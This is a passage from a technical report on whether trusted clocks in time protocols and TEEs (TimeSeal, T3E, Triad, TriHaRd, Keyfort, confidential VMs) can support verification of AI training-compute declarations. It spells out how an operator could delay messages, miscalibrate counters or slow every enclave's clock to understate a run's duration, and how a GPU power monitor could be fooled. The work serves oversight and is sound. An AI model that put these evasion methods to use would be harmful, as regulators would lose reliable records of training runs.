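Cryptography deals with much of the problem when the attacker is an outsider. Network Time Security, a secured version of NTP, authenticates messages so that nobody between the server and the machine can forge or alter them, but it assumes that the server is honest. Nasrullah and Anwar cite a study in which a handful of malicious servers in a public pool could disrupt clocks across entire countries. An operator does not need to infiltrate a pool, because it chooses which server its machines use and may run that server itself. A valid signature from the operator's own server shows only that the operator supplied the time.

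The Precision Time Protocol, common in data centres, is even less suited to this purpose. According to *Encryption is Futile* (Annessi, Fabini and colleagues, 2018), it assumes a trustworthy network that is entirely under the operator's control. That assumption is sensible for a company synchronising its own machines, but a verifier's problem is that the operator controls the network. The protocol also has an unauthenticated field where each device along the route can record how long it held a message, and a false entry there can produce a wrong offset or rate.

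Nasrullah and Anwar report that researchers held machines at a single point in time by replaying old messages in NTP's broadcast mode, in which the server sends the time without waiting for requests. A clock held this way falls behind without ever running backwards. GPS has a similar weakness, because civilian receivers cannot reliably tell a genuine satellite signal from a convincing imitation, and the operator controls the surroundings of a receiver in a data centre.

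Blocked messages are easier to notice. Without them, the machine has to rely on its own crystal, and its clock drifts by a few seconds a day with a good oscillator and up to several minutes with a cheap one. Nasrullah and Anwar consider the sudden absence of messages a fairly obvious sign. If the verifier ran the time server, it would see that requests had stopped arriving, but it could not tell a deliberate block from a broken cable. An agreement would therefore have to specify in advance how the verifier should treat gaps.

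A clock that takes its reference from the operator can fail unnoticed, because a false reference is harder to notice than a missing one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found the same with a monitor that learns what declared work looks like from a recording of a GPU's electric current. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the declared idle time. When the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training while raising no alarm about declared work.

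### Why delay is the hardest problem

A delayed time message still has a valid signature, because the server wrote it and nobody has altered it. Annessi and colleagues explain that checking the signature confirms the sending time in the message but doesn't show how long the message took to arrive. Encryption doesn't help, because someone can hold back a message without reading it.

NTP and other two-way protocols give the right answer only if both journeys take equally long. If the journeys take $d_1$ and $d_2$, the resulting error is

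$$\frac{|d_1 - d_2|}{2}$$

In one example from Annessi and colleagues, a machine's clock is 10 units ahead of the server's. The message from the server takes 2 units and the message to the server takes 8. The machine calculates that its clock is only 7 units ahead, so the clock is still 3 units ahead after the correction.

The machine cannot tell from the timestamps whether messages take the same time to travel in each direction. The exchange with the server gives two equations, one for each direction, with three unknowns: the clock offset and the two travel times. Assuming equal travel times removes one unknown. Measuring the two times separately would require the machine's and server's clocks to agree already, which is what the exchange is meant to achieve.

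Annessi and colleagues confirmed the effect on real machines linked by an encrypted connection. A delay of 50 milliseconds in one direction put the clock off by about 25 milliseconds. When they increased the delay gradually, by one part per million, the clock was more than 7 milliseconds wrong after two hours, with no indication of the error on the machine. A later model of such attacks, *Benchmark for Non-reciprocal Attack Detection on Synchronization* (2025), similarly assumes that a user can notice a change in a link's delay only if it exceeds the resolution of the user's measurements.

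One-way systems such as GPS are more vulnerable to added delay. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) shows that their receivers cannot distinguish an added delay of any size from a clock offset of the same size. The receivers have no round-trip measurement to compare with the expected travel time.

For two-way systems, they prove that three conditions are necessary. In their model, station A has the correct time, station B sets its clock from A, and an attacker is between them. The system has an alert limit, the largest error it may tolerate without raising an alarm.

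1. Both stations must send signals that the attacker cannot predict. Otherwise the attacker could produce a valid message before the real one existed.
2. No other route may be faster than the one the messages take by more than the alert limit, in either direction.
3. Station A must know how long the round trip should take, including any pause at station B, and must be able to measure it, both to within the alert limit.

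Narula and Humphreys also prove that stricter versions of the same conditions are sufficient. The proof relies on the fact that an attacker who cannot forge messages or send signals faster than light can only add delay. Station A detects this delay because it lengthens the round trip.

The second condition is needed because a round trip can take the expected time even when each leg does not. Suppose a message normally takes 50 milliseconds each way, but a faster route would take 20. If the message to station B takes the faster route and the reply takes 80 milliseconds, the round trip still takes the expected 100. Station A detects nothing unusual, although station B's clock is now wrong by 30 milliseconds.

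Network devices determine the route a message takes across the internet, and ordinary routing does not guarantee the shortest path. Nasrullah and Anwar conclude that nobody can completely rule out delay attacks on today's internet. Querying several servers over different routes makes such attacks harder, but they note that this fails if all the routes pass through one malicious device. Every route into a data centre passes through equipment that the operator controls.

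These results are less of a problem for compute declarations, because a verifier checking a 90-day run does not need microsecond precision. Annessi and colleagues conclude that a clock on an untrusted network cannot be both precise and secure, but they define high precision as an error of at most 10 microseconds. If the gradual delay in their experiment had continued for 90 days, the clock would have been seven or eight seconds off.

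They also give a formula for the largest possible error. If a machine rejects any exchange with a round trip longer than $R$, the error is at most

$$\frac{R - m_1 - m_2}{2} + T\rho$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shortest possible travel times in each direction, $T$ is the longest interval between accepted exchanges, and $\rho$ is the fastest the two clocks can drift apart. Take a one-second limit on the round trip, one accepted exchange a day, a drift of 20 parts per million, and no knowledge of the route, so that $m_1$ and $m_2$ are zero. The error can never exceed about 2.2 seconds. To put the clock 21 days behind, someone would have to hold a message back for 42 days, and the machine would have rejected it after one second.

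Narula and Humphreys's conditions are also easy to meet when the alert limit is an hour. No route can be an hour faster than one that takes a fraction of a second, so it no longer matters that the shortest path isn't guaranteed. An error of up to an hour would barely change the compute total.

All of these guarantees assume that station B keeps its keys secret from the attacker, replies after the agreed pause and uses the time it receives. In a compute declaration, station B belongs to the operator, who decides whether the software rejects slow exchanges and may be able to alter the counter that measures the round trip. Bettinger and colleagues describe how, if both the check and the counter fail, a slowed clock can seem to agree with a time authority because it is compared with an old reply.

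The verifier can still measure the round trip with its own clock. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses round trips to check where a rented GPU is. It explains that a host can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows, so a quick reply shows that the responding machine is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away. A quick signed reply from a clock that includes the verifier's nonce shows when the reply was signed, but not when the events in the record happened. A host with physical control can also cut the power or decline to answer.

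### Commercial operators and the risk of being caught

Most operators of large clusters are companies, and a company has a lot to lose from a false declaration, including large fines in Europe. Some of its engineers would have to know about the deception, and any of them might report it. The company also needs the correct time for its own work. For example, a security certificate has a start date, so a machine whose clock was three weeks behind would reject a certificate issued yesterday.

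These are good reasons to expect most declarations to be honest, but they are less useful for judging whether a verifier can rely on the clock when a declaration is dishonest. Ansari divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced groups in permissive jurisdictions, and states. Ansari expects firms to work mainly through software and firmware, not physical tampering, which makes it improbable that they would interfere with crystals. Ansari thinks signed firmware and secure boot, a startup process that loads only approved software, could in principle address attacks by firms. Those defences would stop a firm from running a modified operating system, but the firm can set a false date without modifying any software.

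Ansari proposes that protection against firms should make cheating more expensive than compliance. An ordinary system clock has almost no protection by that standard, since changing it costs next to nothing. Ansari argues that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one at a time, but the size of a cluster does little to protect its clocks, because a single time server can supply the wrong time to every machine that depends on it.

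Penalties can deter an operator from changing its clock only if someone might catch the change, and that depends mostly on whether an outsider compares the clock with another. An error large enough to be useful is far larger than ordinary drift, so it is hard to explain as drift. If a verifier could see the clock that the record actually uses, and might compare it with another at any time, the operator would have a strong reason not to change it.

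The think tank CNAS (2024) distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for controls on AI chips. A company that would cheat only if it could hide it is covertly adversarial. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips could be secure enough for such cases if inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari recommends a similar standard, modelled on international nuclear inspections. This standard would suit a crystal or a real-time clock in a sealed enclosure. But an administrator can change the date through the operating system without breaking a seal, so an inspector who later opened the machine would find it intact.

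## Trusted time inside protected environments

A program inside a trusted execution environment still needs a source of time. Since 2019, researchers have published several services that aim to give protected programs a time the host computer cannot falsify. Most were designed for cloud computing, where a customer rents machines from a company it does not fully trust. A compute declaration is a harder case, because one operator may own every machine in the service and the network between them. A verifier can rely on a service only if its guarantee holds under those conditions and nobody has physically extracted the protected programs' signing keys.

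### SGX trusted time and TimeSeal

Most of these services run on Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a TEE that keeps the sensitive part of a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave. SGX used to have a trusted-time function, which *Quality of Time* (Anwar, 2019) describes. The time came from a battery-backed clock in a management engine separate from the main processor, where the operating system could not change it. An enclave supplied by Intel read the clock and sent the value, in whole seconds, to the program's enclave. Encryption prevented the operating system from altering the message, and a sequence number prevented it from replaying an old one.

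The operating system still carried the message and could deliver it late. In *Applications and Challenges in Securing Time*, Anwar and Srivastava delayed each message by a random amount of up to one second, which produced errors of several seconds. In Anwar's results, intervals that the function measured as one second had lasted anywhere from almost zero to 2.5 seconds. A constant delay would have left the intervals unchanged.

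Errors of a few seconds would not affect a compute declaration. An operator who delays a time reading, even by weeks, can make a training run look longer but never shorter, provided the program controls when the accelerators work. If the program receives one reading before training starts and requests another after training ends, the first must date from before the start and the second from after the end, so the interval between them covers the whole run.

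The operator gains no extra power here from owning the network and the other machines, because the clock and the program are in the same computer. But the function did not give a calendar date. Anwar and Srivastava explain that it counted seconds from a random starting point, which differed between enclaves. It could support a claim about how long a run lasted, but not about which month it took place.

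A verifier would need this function on Linux servers, but Intel states that SGX offers no way to get trusted time there, and that it removed the supporting services from all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its development kit. In *T3E*, Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023) date the removal to 2020 and say they found no official reason for it. They mention two possible causes: a licensing problem with a Linux driver, and Intel's shift of SGX towards servers, which do not use the same management engine. Intel suggests calling an outside time source through the unprotected part of the application. The operator controls that part, so it can supply a false time unless the source signs its replies, and it can delay even signed replies.

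*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) presents a service that used Intel's function while it still existed and tried to counter the delays. One thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others in the same program) asks for the time continuously and notes each new second. Other threads repeat a short loop and count the repetitions, which divides the second into smaller parts. In its simplest form, the calculation is

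$$\text{time} = S + \frac{n}{m}$$

where $S$ is the last whole second received, $n$ is the number of repetitions since then, and $m$ is the recent average per second. If the threads usually count 10,000 repetitions a second and have counted 2,500 since the last reading, a quarter of a second has passed. Anwar measured a resolution of 0.1 milliseconds. The counts also help to expose late messages, because an unusually high count between two readings suggests that the second one was late. TimeSeal then corrects its clock in small steps, so that it never runs backwards.

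The operating system decides when each thread runs, so it could also distort the count by pausing threads. TimeSeal makes this harder by having several threads take turns, with an order and turn length that change every second. In Anwar's tests, pausing some threads caused errors of tens of milliseconds. Combined with the message delays, the errors reached hundreds of milliseconds.

These results assume an attacker who wants to stay hidden. If a host stops all the counting threads or withholds the time for long, Anwar treats this as an outage, which the service makes visible but does not prevent. A verifier could accept such outages as long as missing records count against the operator. The larger problem is that TimeSeal cannot work without the function that Intel removed. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Aion Attacks* that timers built purely in enclave software cannot be made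 reliable on existing processors, so the counting threads could not keep time alone either.

### T3E and the security chip's clock

T3E, a service designed by Hamidy and colleagues, replaces the Intel clock that is no longer available with the one in the computer's trusted platform module (TPM). During set-up, the enclave gets the date from an outside time authority and records the TPM's reading at the same time. It then requests a new signed reading at intervals and adds the elapsed time to the original date. Nonces in the requests prevent the host from reusing old replies.

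The readings are slow. On three test machines, Hamidy and colleagues measured average times between about 30 and 400 milliseconds for one reading, depending on the machine and the type of signature. An enclave that needs the time more often has to use the same reading several times, and it cannot tell whether the host is holding back the next one. T3E therefore limits how many times the enclave may use one reading:

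$$c_{max} = \frac{\text{average time between TPM readings}}{\text{average time per operation}}$$

If readings arrive every 30 milliseconds and each operation that needs a timestamp takes half a millisecond, the enclave can use each reading at most 60 times before waiting for a new one. A host that delays readings will therefore slow the application down, and the application's users may notice.

This defence suits a busy service, such as one that stamps documents all day. Hamidy and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be ideal for programs that rarely need the time, such as one that keeps a training record. If that program writes one entry an hour and has a limit of 60 uses per reading, it could use the same reading for two and a half days before stopping. Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023) also object in *Triad* that if the client never gives up waiting, the host can delay a reading for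 as long as it likes, so the error has no upper limit. The limit on uses is also hard to set, because the right number depends on the program, its workload and the hardware.

T3E has a more basic weakness when the operator owns the machine. Hamidy and colleagues argue that nobody can speed up its clock because only signed TPM readings move it forward, but this holds only if the TPM itself runs at the right rate. According to Anwar, someone with the owner's authorisation can move a TPM's clock forward or change its frequency, and in a data centre the operator is the owner. A TPM set to run slow would still sign every reading correctly, and after set-up T3E would have no independent clock to check it against.

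### Triad's group of enclaves

Triad uses a newer version of SGX instead of the TPM. In this version, an enclave can read the processor's counter without going through the operating system. While the enclave is running, the operating system cannot change the value it reads. But the operating system can interrupt the enclave at any time, and afterward the enclave cannot tell how long it was stopped or whether someone changed the counter in the meantime. The longest uninterrupted period that Fernandez and colleagues recorded was about 1.6 seconds, so no single enclave can keep time for a whole training run.

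Their solution is to run three enclaves on different machines that restore one another's time:

1. Each enclave stores a current timestamp and updates it from the counter several times per millisecond.
2. When an interruption occurs, the processor sets a flag. The enclave marks its timestamp as "tainted" and stops answering requests for the time.
3. The enclave asks each of its peers in turn for an untainted timestamp. If the one it receives is later than its own last timestamp, it adopts it. If not, it keeps its own and adds the smallest possible increment, so that its time never goes backwards.
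4. If all three enclaves have tainted timestamps, they ask an outside time authority.

Each enclave must also measure how fast its counter runs. At the start, it requests a reply from the time authority after a set delay, and compares that delay with the change in its counter. Later it checks the counter against the number of additions the processor can complete in two milliseconds. If the two differ by more than 5%, the enclave shuts down and must recalibrate.

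Five percent is a loose limit for compute accounting. A counter that ran 4% slow would pass the check, and that error would be just enough to bring the $1.04 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run in the earlier example below the European threshold.

An event that happens during an interruption must fall between the last timestamp before it and the first one after it. Fernandez and colleagues express the largest possible error as

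$$\epsilon = \Delta + RTT$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of the interruption and $RTT$ is the round-trip time of the message that restores the clock. If the host stops an enclave for three hours and a peer then replies within a millisecond, the timestamp of an event in between could be wrong by about three hours. The bound tells a program how uncertain a timestamp is, but does not limit how uncertain a host can make it.

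Without interference, the three clocks had average errors of less than half a millisecond, and the largest error was 28 milliseconds. Fernandez and colleagues advise that applications treat events within tens of milliseconds of each other as simultaneous. The enclaves relied almost entirely on their own counters. In a 500-second test, about 300 million timestamps came from those counters, about 1,700 from peers, and one from the outside server.

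To achieve this, the researchers adjusted the operating system to interrupt the enclaves less often. An enclave took about four seconds to reach 1,000 interruptions with the standard settings and more than ten minutes with the new ones.

Triad's assumptions come close to what a verifier needs. Fernandez and colleagues allow the adversary to control the operating system on every machine, including those of the peers, and to drop, delay or repeat any message between them. Only the outside time authority has to be beyond the adversary's reach, though they also assume that the adversary is reluctant to cause long outages. If Triad worked as intended under these assumptions, a single operator could own all three machines without being able to falsify the time. But Fernandez and colleagues measured Triad's accuracy only in normal operation, without attacks.

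### How one host could mislead the others

Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) carried out the missing tests in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*. The original code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran three nodes (enclaves serving the time) on one machine.

Even without interference, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, compared with the 15 that the Network Time Protocol allows. Over 90 days that would add up to about 14 minutes, too little to matter in a compute declaration. Bettinger and colleagues attribute the drift to Triad's short calibration, which measures the counter's rate over about a second, whereas the Network Time Protocol uses periods between 16 seconds and 36 hours.

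The short calibration also lets the host change a clock's rate. An enclave cannot distinguish the time a message spent on the network from the time the authority waited before replying. In an exchange of about a second, a delay of a tenth of a second can shift the calculated rate by around 10%. In one test, a hostile host made its own node lose 91 milliseconds every second, and in another it made the node gain 113. The check against the processor's additions did not help, because the counter was running correctly and only the enclave's conversion from counter to real time was wrong.

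The hostile node's fast clock also affected the two honest nodes, whose clocks repeatedly jumped forward to match it. After an interruption, a Triad node adopts a peer's timestamp if that timestamp is later than its own, so over time the whole group follows the fastest clock. A clock that gains 113 milliseconds a second is about 2.7 hours ahead after a day. The error can persist because the nodes contact the time authority only when all three have been interrupted at once.

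The slow clock's error did not spread in this way, because the honest nodes ignored its earlier timestamps. The slow node requested the time only after an interruption, and then caught up with the others. But the host controls how often interruptions occur, and when they were rare, the slow clock ran almost without correction. The adjustment that improves Triad's accuracy in normal operation therefore weakens its security against a hostile host.

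An operator who wants to understate a run's duration does not need the error to spread, because it can slow all three clocks itself. If each clock lost 91 milliseconds per second, the 111 days in the June 20 case would appear as about 101. That would not hide all three weeks, but it would lower an estimate based on duration by 9%. There would be no honest node to correct the others, and the operator would also influence how often all three enclaves were interrupted together and had to contact the authority.

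The timestamps would still carry valid signatures and never go backwards. Bettinger and colleagues found that the interference did not make the service less available, so an outage would not reveal it. But a verifier who compared one of these clocks with its own would notice, because a clock that loses 91 milliseconds a second falls more than two hours behind in a day.

### TriHaRd's checks between peers

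Several of the same researchers then designed TriHaRd, released in December 2025, to remove these weaknesses. They describe it as Byzantine-resilient, meaning it keeps working correctly even if a limited number of the machines behave in an arbitrary or hostile way.

The main change is that peers can no longer set one another's clocks. Each enclave takes its time and rate only from the outside authority. It first measures its counter over a long period, such as 100 seconds, and afterwards makes only small corrections. Even when a host supplied a starting value for the counter's frequency that was wrong by more than 100 million cycles a second, the enclave's own measurement generally came out correct to within about 10. The clock then has to stay close to the authority's. With a permitted drift of 15 microseconds per second and a check every 64 seconds, the largest acceptable difference is

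$$15 \times 64 = 960 \text{ microseconds.}$$

Between these checks, the enclaves compare their clocks with one another. An enclave may give out timestamps only if its clock agrees with those of enough peers, as measured by both the enclave and each of those peers. Sequence numbers prevent a host from presenting an old reply as a new one.

TriHaRd also limits how long a host can keep an enclave away from its peers. If an enclave goes 1.5 seconds without an interruption, it marks its timestamp as tainted and has to pass the comparison again. A jump of more than 100 microseconds in the counter during an interruption triggers an alarm.

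Bettinger and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the hosts are hostile, at most $f$ out of $2f + 1$. An enclave needs the agreement of $f$ peers. If its own host is hostile, at most $f - 1$ of its peers can be on hostile hosts, so at least one honest peer has to agree. With three machines and one hostile host, the enclave on the hostile host would need one of the two honest peers to agree.

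The results were much better than Triad's:

| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| No interference, one machine | Drifted by hundreds of microseconds per second or more | Stayed within 50 microseconds of the reference |
| No interference, separate machines | Drifted by tens of milliseconds, or by seconds when interruptions were rare | Stayed within about 1 millisecond |
| One hostile host slows its own node | Lost 93 milliseconds every second | Stayed within 130 microseconds |
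| Largest undetected error in the slow node's counter frequency | About 10% | About 0.007% |
| One hostile host speeds up its own node | Gained hundreds of milliseconds per second or more | Stopped giving timestamps once the error passed the limit |

The slow node in TriHaRd could stay accurate only by repeatedly correcting its clock before its peers checked it. These corrections interrupted its service, so it could supply timestamps only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the honest nodes. A host that tried to introduce a larger error would reduce its node's availability further.

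Bettinger and colleagues ran the attack tests on a single machine, with a simulated network delay of 30 milliseconds to the time authority. For their tests on separate machines, they rented servers that lacked a processor feature for detecting interruptions, so they imitated it in software. These limits leave some doubt about how TriHaRd would perform across a real data centre, but even an error a thousand times larger would be harmless in a compute declaration.

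The assumption about honest hosts is a more serious obstacle. If one operator owns all three machines, every host may be hostile, and the proof that at least one honest peer must agree no longer applies. The operator could slow all three clocks equally, and they would still agree with one another. The check against the authority would remain, but Bettinger and colleagues added the comparison between peers because they found that a host could make a slow clock pass that check. Adding more machines would not restore the guarantee unless someone other than the operator controlled more than half of them.

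TriHaRd is more secure than Triad partly because its security guarantee is narrower. Triad was meant to withstand hostile software on every machine, but it did not. TriHaRd withstood hostile software on one machine out of three, and its design does not guarantee protection if all three are compromised.

Both services also assume that the attacker wants to keep the service running. A cloud company has that incentive, because its customers would leave if their programs kept stopping. An operator with something to hide might prefer a gap in the record to a truthful timestamp. TriHaRd creates such a gap by withholding timestamps when it detects an inconsistency.

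### Time spent inside a RISC-V enclave

A design for another type of processor does not need peers. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a set of tools for enclaves on RISC-V, an open processor design. Keyfort is meant mainly for cars and small connected devices. One example in the paper is a car feature that the owner pays for by the hour. The owner possesses the car and has a reason to under-report use of the feature, much as an operator possesses the accelerators and may have a reason to under-report a training run.

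Keyfort relies on the Security Monitor, a small piece of firmware that manages the enclaves and runs with more privileges than the operating system. The monitor reads a hardware counter that advances at a constant rate. Each time the processor enters an enclave, the monitor notes the reading, and each time it leaves, the monitor adds the difference to a running total:

$$t_E \leftarrow t_E + (t - t_{entry})$$

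If the processor enters the enclave when the counter reads 5,000 and leaves when it reads 8,000, the total rises by 3,000 ticks. The enclave can retrieve this total at any time. It can also read the counter directly to get the number of ticks since the device last restarted.

On a small four-core test board, requesting the enclave's running time took 7.22 microseconds, compared with 0.36 microseconds for reading the counter directly. The timekeeping code was only about 50 lines long, so a verifier's experts could examine it without much effort.

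Keyfort doesn't use other machines or the network, so the operator gains nothing from owning them. Its security depends on the firmware instead. Wilde and colleagues note that any firmware running at the monitor's privilege level could set the counter to an arbitrary value, so they have the monitor reserve the counter's address for itself when the device starts. They consider attackers who physically control the device, but assume that these attackers cannot compromise the monitor or the hardware. An operator who could install a modified monitor and still produce a valid attestation could report any running time.

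The running total also does not measure the length of a training run. It rises only while the main processor is executing the enclave, but accelerators can keep working while the operating system runs another program. A program that supervises a 90-day run might be active for only a few hours. The monitor keeps the total in temporary memory, so a restart erases it, and the signed attestation report does not include it. The program would have to save the total and put it into its own record. Reading the counter directly includes the time when the enclave is inactive, but the counter also starts again after a restart and does not give a date.

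### Time in confidential virtual machines

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, and are becoming common among cloud providers. Both protect the guest's counter from tampering by the hypervisor more strongly than SGX does. According to Bettinger and colleagues, who cite Intel's 2024 specification, TDX also forbids software inside the protected machine from writing to the counter. Wilde and colleagues list a trusted timer among TDX's features.

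Bettinger and colleagues, citing a 2024 thesis from Graz University of Technology, write that under AMD's SecureTSC the hypervisor and the guests can still modify the timestamp counter, but that this does not affect other guests, whose counters continue to rise steadily. On that description, SecureTSC protects each virtual machine from its host and neighbours, but does not clearly protect a verifier from the people who run the virtual machine.

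That difference matters little in an ordinary cloud, where the customer controls the virtual machine and the cloud company controls the host, because the customer has no reason to deceive itself about the time. But when a developer trains a model on its own cluster, it controls both. TDX would still prevent changes from inside the guest, so a program could reliably measure the length of a period by reading the counter directly at the beginning and end. With SecureTSC, a verifier would first have to establish whether the guest's own administrator could change the reading.

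Neither feature supplies a calendar date. The date still comes from the operating system inside the virtual machine, and an administrator can set it as on any other computer.

A verifier would also have more software to examine than with an enclave, because a confidential virtual machine places a whole operating system inside the protected area. Bettinger and colleagues chose to build on SGX for that reason, and because researchers are still finding ways to attack confidential virtual machines. For a training record, the verifier would have to examine the administrator's powers as well as look for faults in the code.

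## The proposed system-wide trusted clock

Services such as T3E and TriHaRd supply trusted time only to programs inside a TEE. Nasrullah and Anwar end their 2025 survey by recommending a clock that every program on a machine could read, inside a TEE or not. They call it a hardware-software co-design, meaning that engineers would plan the circuits and code together. They did not build a prototype or give figures for the clock's cost or accuracy.

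### Complaints about clocks inside TEEs

The recommendation responds to two flaws that Nasrullah and Anwar find in earlier services, mainly TimeSeal and T3E. First, any program that needs trusted time has to move into the TEE. Each added program enlarges the trusted computing base, all the code that must work correctly for the TEE to stay secure, and some of these programs may come from untrustworthy sources. Second, the services don't synchronise securely with an outside clock.

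Software inside TEEs has serious faults. According to the survey, from 2018 to 2023 researchers found 50 vulnerabilities in OP-TEE, an operating system for TEEs on Arm processors, and 22 in the TEE software for Nvidia's Tegra chips, 17 of them critical. Someone who exploits such a fault may be able to take over the TEE's clock. Programs that relied on it would then have no trustworthy clock, because they had already ruled out the operating system's.

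The complaint about trusted code matters less for a compute declaration than for a phone or a car. Many programs on those devices need the time, but a declaration needs only one, to write the training record. SGX also gives each program its own enclave, so a fault in one does not directly expose the others.

The complaint about synchronisation applies to TimeSeal, which counts from an arbitrary starting point, and to T3E, which gets the date only once, during set-up. It no longer applies to every such service, because TriHaRd, which Bettinger and colleagues released ten months after the survey, checks its clock against an outside authority about once a minute.

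### A counter that software cannot change

The co-design centres on a hardware counter that runs at a fixed rate, even when the processor is saving power, and that software cannot write to. Any program could read it, at any privilege level and inside or outside a virtual machine. Nasrullah and Anwar also require that a program can read the counter and its frequency in one step, so that nothing can interrupt the processor between the two readings.

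The frequency needs protection because a correct count gives the wrong time if the program divides it by the wrong number. At one billion cycles a second, the counter advances by $7.776 \times 10^{15}$ in 90 days. If the operating system told the program that the frequency was 1.1 billion, the program would calculate

$$\frac{7.776 \times 10^{15}}{1.1 \times 10^{9}} \approx 7.07 \text{ million seconds, or about } 81.8 \text{ days.}$$

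The tests on Triad exposed a similar weakness, in which the counter was right but the enclave's estimate of its frequency was wrong. With the co-design, a program would get the frequency from the hardware instead of estimating it from messages that the host can delay.

Each program could then keep its own local clock, and a hypervisor could no longer give a virtual machine an altered count. This would also prevent legitimate adjustments. Bettinger and colleagues note that hypervisors adjust the counter when a virtual machine moves, for example from one processor core to another. Without that adjustment, the count would jump when a virtual machine moved to another computer, and the virtual machine would have to correct for the jump itself.

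Current processors already have fixed-rate counters, and the co-design would extend to ordinary programs the protection that Intel TDX gives a virtual machine's counter.

### A separate processor for synchronisation

The counter does not give the date, so the co-design adds a small co-processor used only to synchronise with an outside clock. Untrusted software could not control the co-processor, which would write its results to extra registers (small storage locations) on the main chip. Every program could read these registers, but no processor running untrusted software could write to them.

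Suppose the counter shows that a machine has been on for two hours, and the registers show that it started at 07:00. A program reading both would calculate 09:00. An administrator could still change the operating system's date, but that would not affect the registers or any program that used them.

The Time Card inspired Nasrullah and Anwar's co-processor. Facebook's *Open sourcing a more precise time appliance* (2021) describes this add-on circuit board, which turns an ordinary server into a time server for a data centre. The card carries a satellite receiver, a miniature atomic clock and an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture).

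The receiver supplies the time of day and one electrical pulse per second. Between pulses, the FPGA uses the atomic clock to count steps of 8 nanoseconds. A full second should contain 125 million steps, so any other count reveals an error in the clock's rate, which the card then corrects. If the satellite signal disappears, the card keeps time using only the atomic clock. Facebook set a limit of one microsecond of drift in 24 hours without a signal, and in its test the card drifted by less than 300 nanoseconds.

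A compute declaration needs far less precision than this. The Open Compute Project, the industry group that publishes the card's specification, also accepts a good crystal that drifts by 22 microseconds. If it drifted that much each day, the error after 90 days would be about two milliseconds.

The card's designers had no reason to protect the clock against the card's owner. The specification's short security section covers outsiders who jam or imitate satellite signals. The Open Compute Project recommends receivers that check the signal's signature and software that rejects sudden jumps in time or position, but a false signal could avoid such jumps by drifting slowly. The card also accepts an outside frequency signal in place of its atomic clock, so whoever supplies that signal sets the clock's rate. A verifier inspecting the card would see nothing wrong, but the card's time would differ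 more and more from that of an independent clock.

Nasrullah and Anwar acknowledge that the Time Card's design does not specifically address secure synchronisation, but they see no fundamental barrier to adding it. That seems right for a card whose owner wants the correct time. A card that also has to resist interference by its owner would need a different design, because the owner controls its antenna, connectors and software.

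### Firmware and formal verification

A precise clock that every program can read creates a security problem, because a hostile program can use it to measure tiny differences in how long other programs' operations take and sometimes work out secret data from them. Nasrullah and Anwar would therefore let the machine's firmware, the low-level code that runs beneath the operating system, decide which programs may read the clock and how precisely.

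Coarse clock readings would be precise enough for a compute declaration. For the 10,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example, a clock that showed only whole minutes would change the total by about 0.002% of the European threshold.

Nasrullah and Anwar chose firmware for this role because it can be small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design or program meets its specification. Such proofs exist for some hypervisors and parts of operating systems, but whole operating systems are too large and complex. The survey reported no known application of the method to timekeeping software.

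The tools are also immature. One team partly verified Network Time Security and found two vulnerabilities, but it could not verify the full specification because its tool had no way to represent time and clocks. Nasrullah and Anwar list building a tool that can represent them as a major research challenge. Even a complete proof would cover only the design, so a verifier would still need evidence that the machine in the data centre runs the verified firmware.

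### Timeguard's working prototype

The same two researchers, Nasrullah and Anwar, had already built a service with a similar aim. *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD* (2024) describes this service, which delivers trusted time to programs outside the TEE. Timeguard shows what such a service can achieve and how much overhead it adds, although it uses existing hardware and so is not a prototype of the co-design.

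Timeguard runs on Arm TrustZone, a TEE that divides the processor's time between a "normal world", with the usual operating system and programs, and a "secure world" with its own small operating system. A program in the normal world usually has to send requests to the secure world through the normal world's operating system, which can delay the requests or change the answers. Timeguard has two ways to avoid this.

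In passive mode, the program tries to access a piece of protected memory. The hardware reports the attempt directly to the secure world, without involving the normal operating system. While it waits, the program runs a short loop that counts processor cycles. Timeguard's code in the secure world then reads the trusted counter and subtracts the delays:

$$t = t_A - t_L - t_S$$

Here $t_A$ is the counter's time, $t_L$ is how long the program waited in the loop, and $t_S$ is the usual time for switching between worlds. With a counter reading of 5,000 microseconds, a wait of 2 and a usual switching time of 10, the timestamp is 4,988 microseconds. The secure world puts this value directly into a processor register and lets the program continue.

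In active mode, the program reads the counter itself, which is much faster. The operating system could interfere by changing the hardware setting that allows direct reads. A watchdog in the secure world inspects this setting at random moments. If it finds a change, it switches off a signal that programs use to check whether they can trust the time.

Nasrullah and Anwar tested Timeguard on an i.MX6 development board, a small computer with four processor cores running at 996 MHz.

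| | Passive mode | Active mode |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | About 1 microsecond | Within 11.56 milliseconds |
| Cycles for one timestamp | About 13,000 on one core, more than 27,000 on several | 47 |
| Speed compared with Linux's own clock function | 12 times slower | 20 times faster |
| Share of processor time used | 3.9% | 1.2% with 1,000 inspections a second |

The active mode detects more attacks when the watchdog inspects more often. When inspections averaged one every 20 milliseconds, it detected between 4% and 20% of the attacks in each 10-millisecond period, depending on the type of attack. When they averaged one every millisecond, it detected between 69% and 94%.

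For comparison, the researchers rebuilt TimeSeal on the same board. Its errors reached at least 42 milliseconds when the operating system paused its threads and at least 163 milliseconds when the operating system delayed messages. Timeguard needed about 150 lines of trusted code however many programs used it, while TimeSeal needed about 250 lines per program, or about 25,000 for 100 programs.

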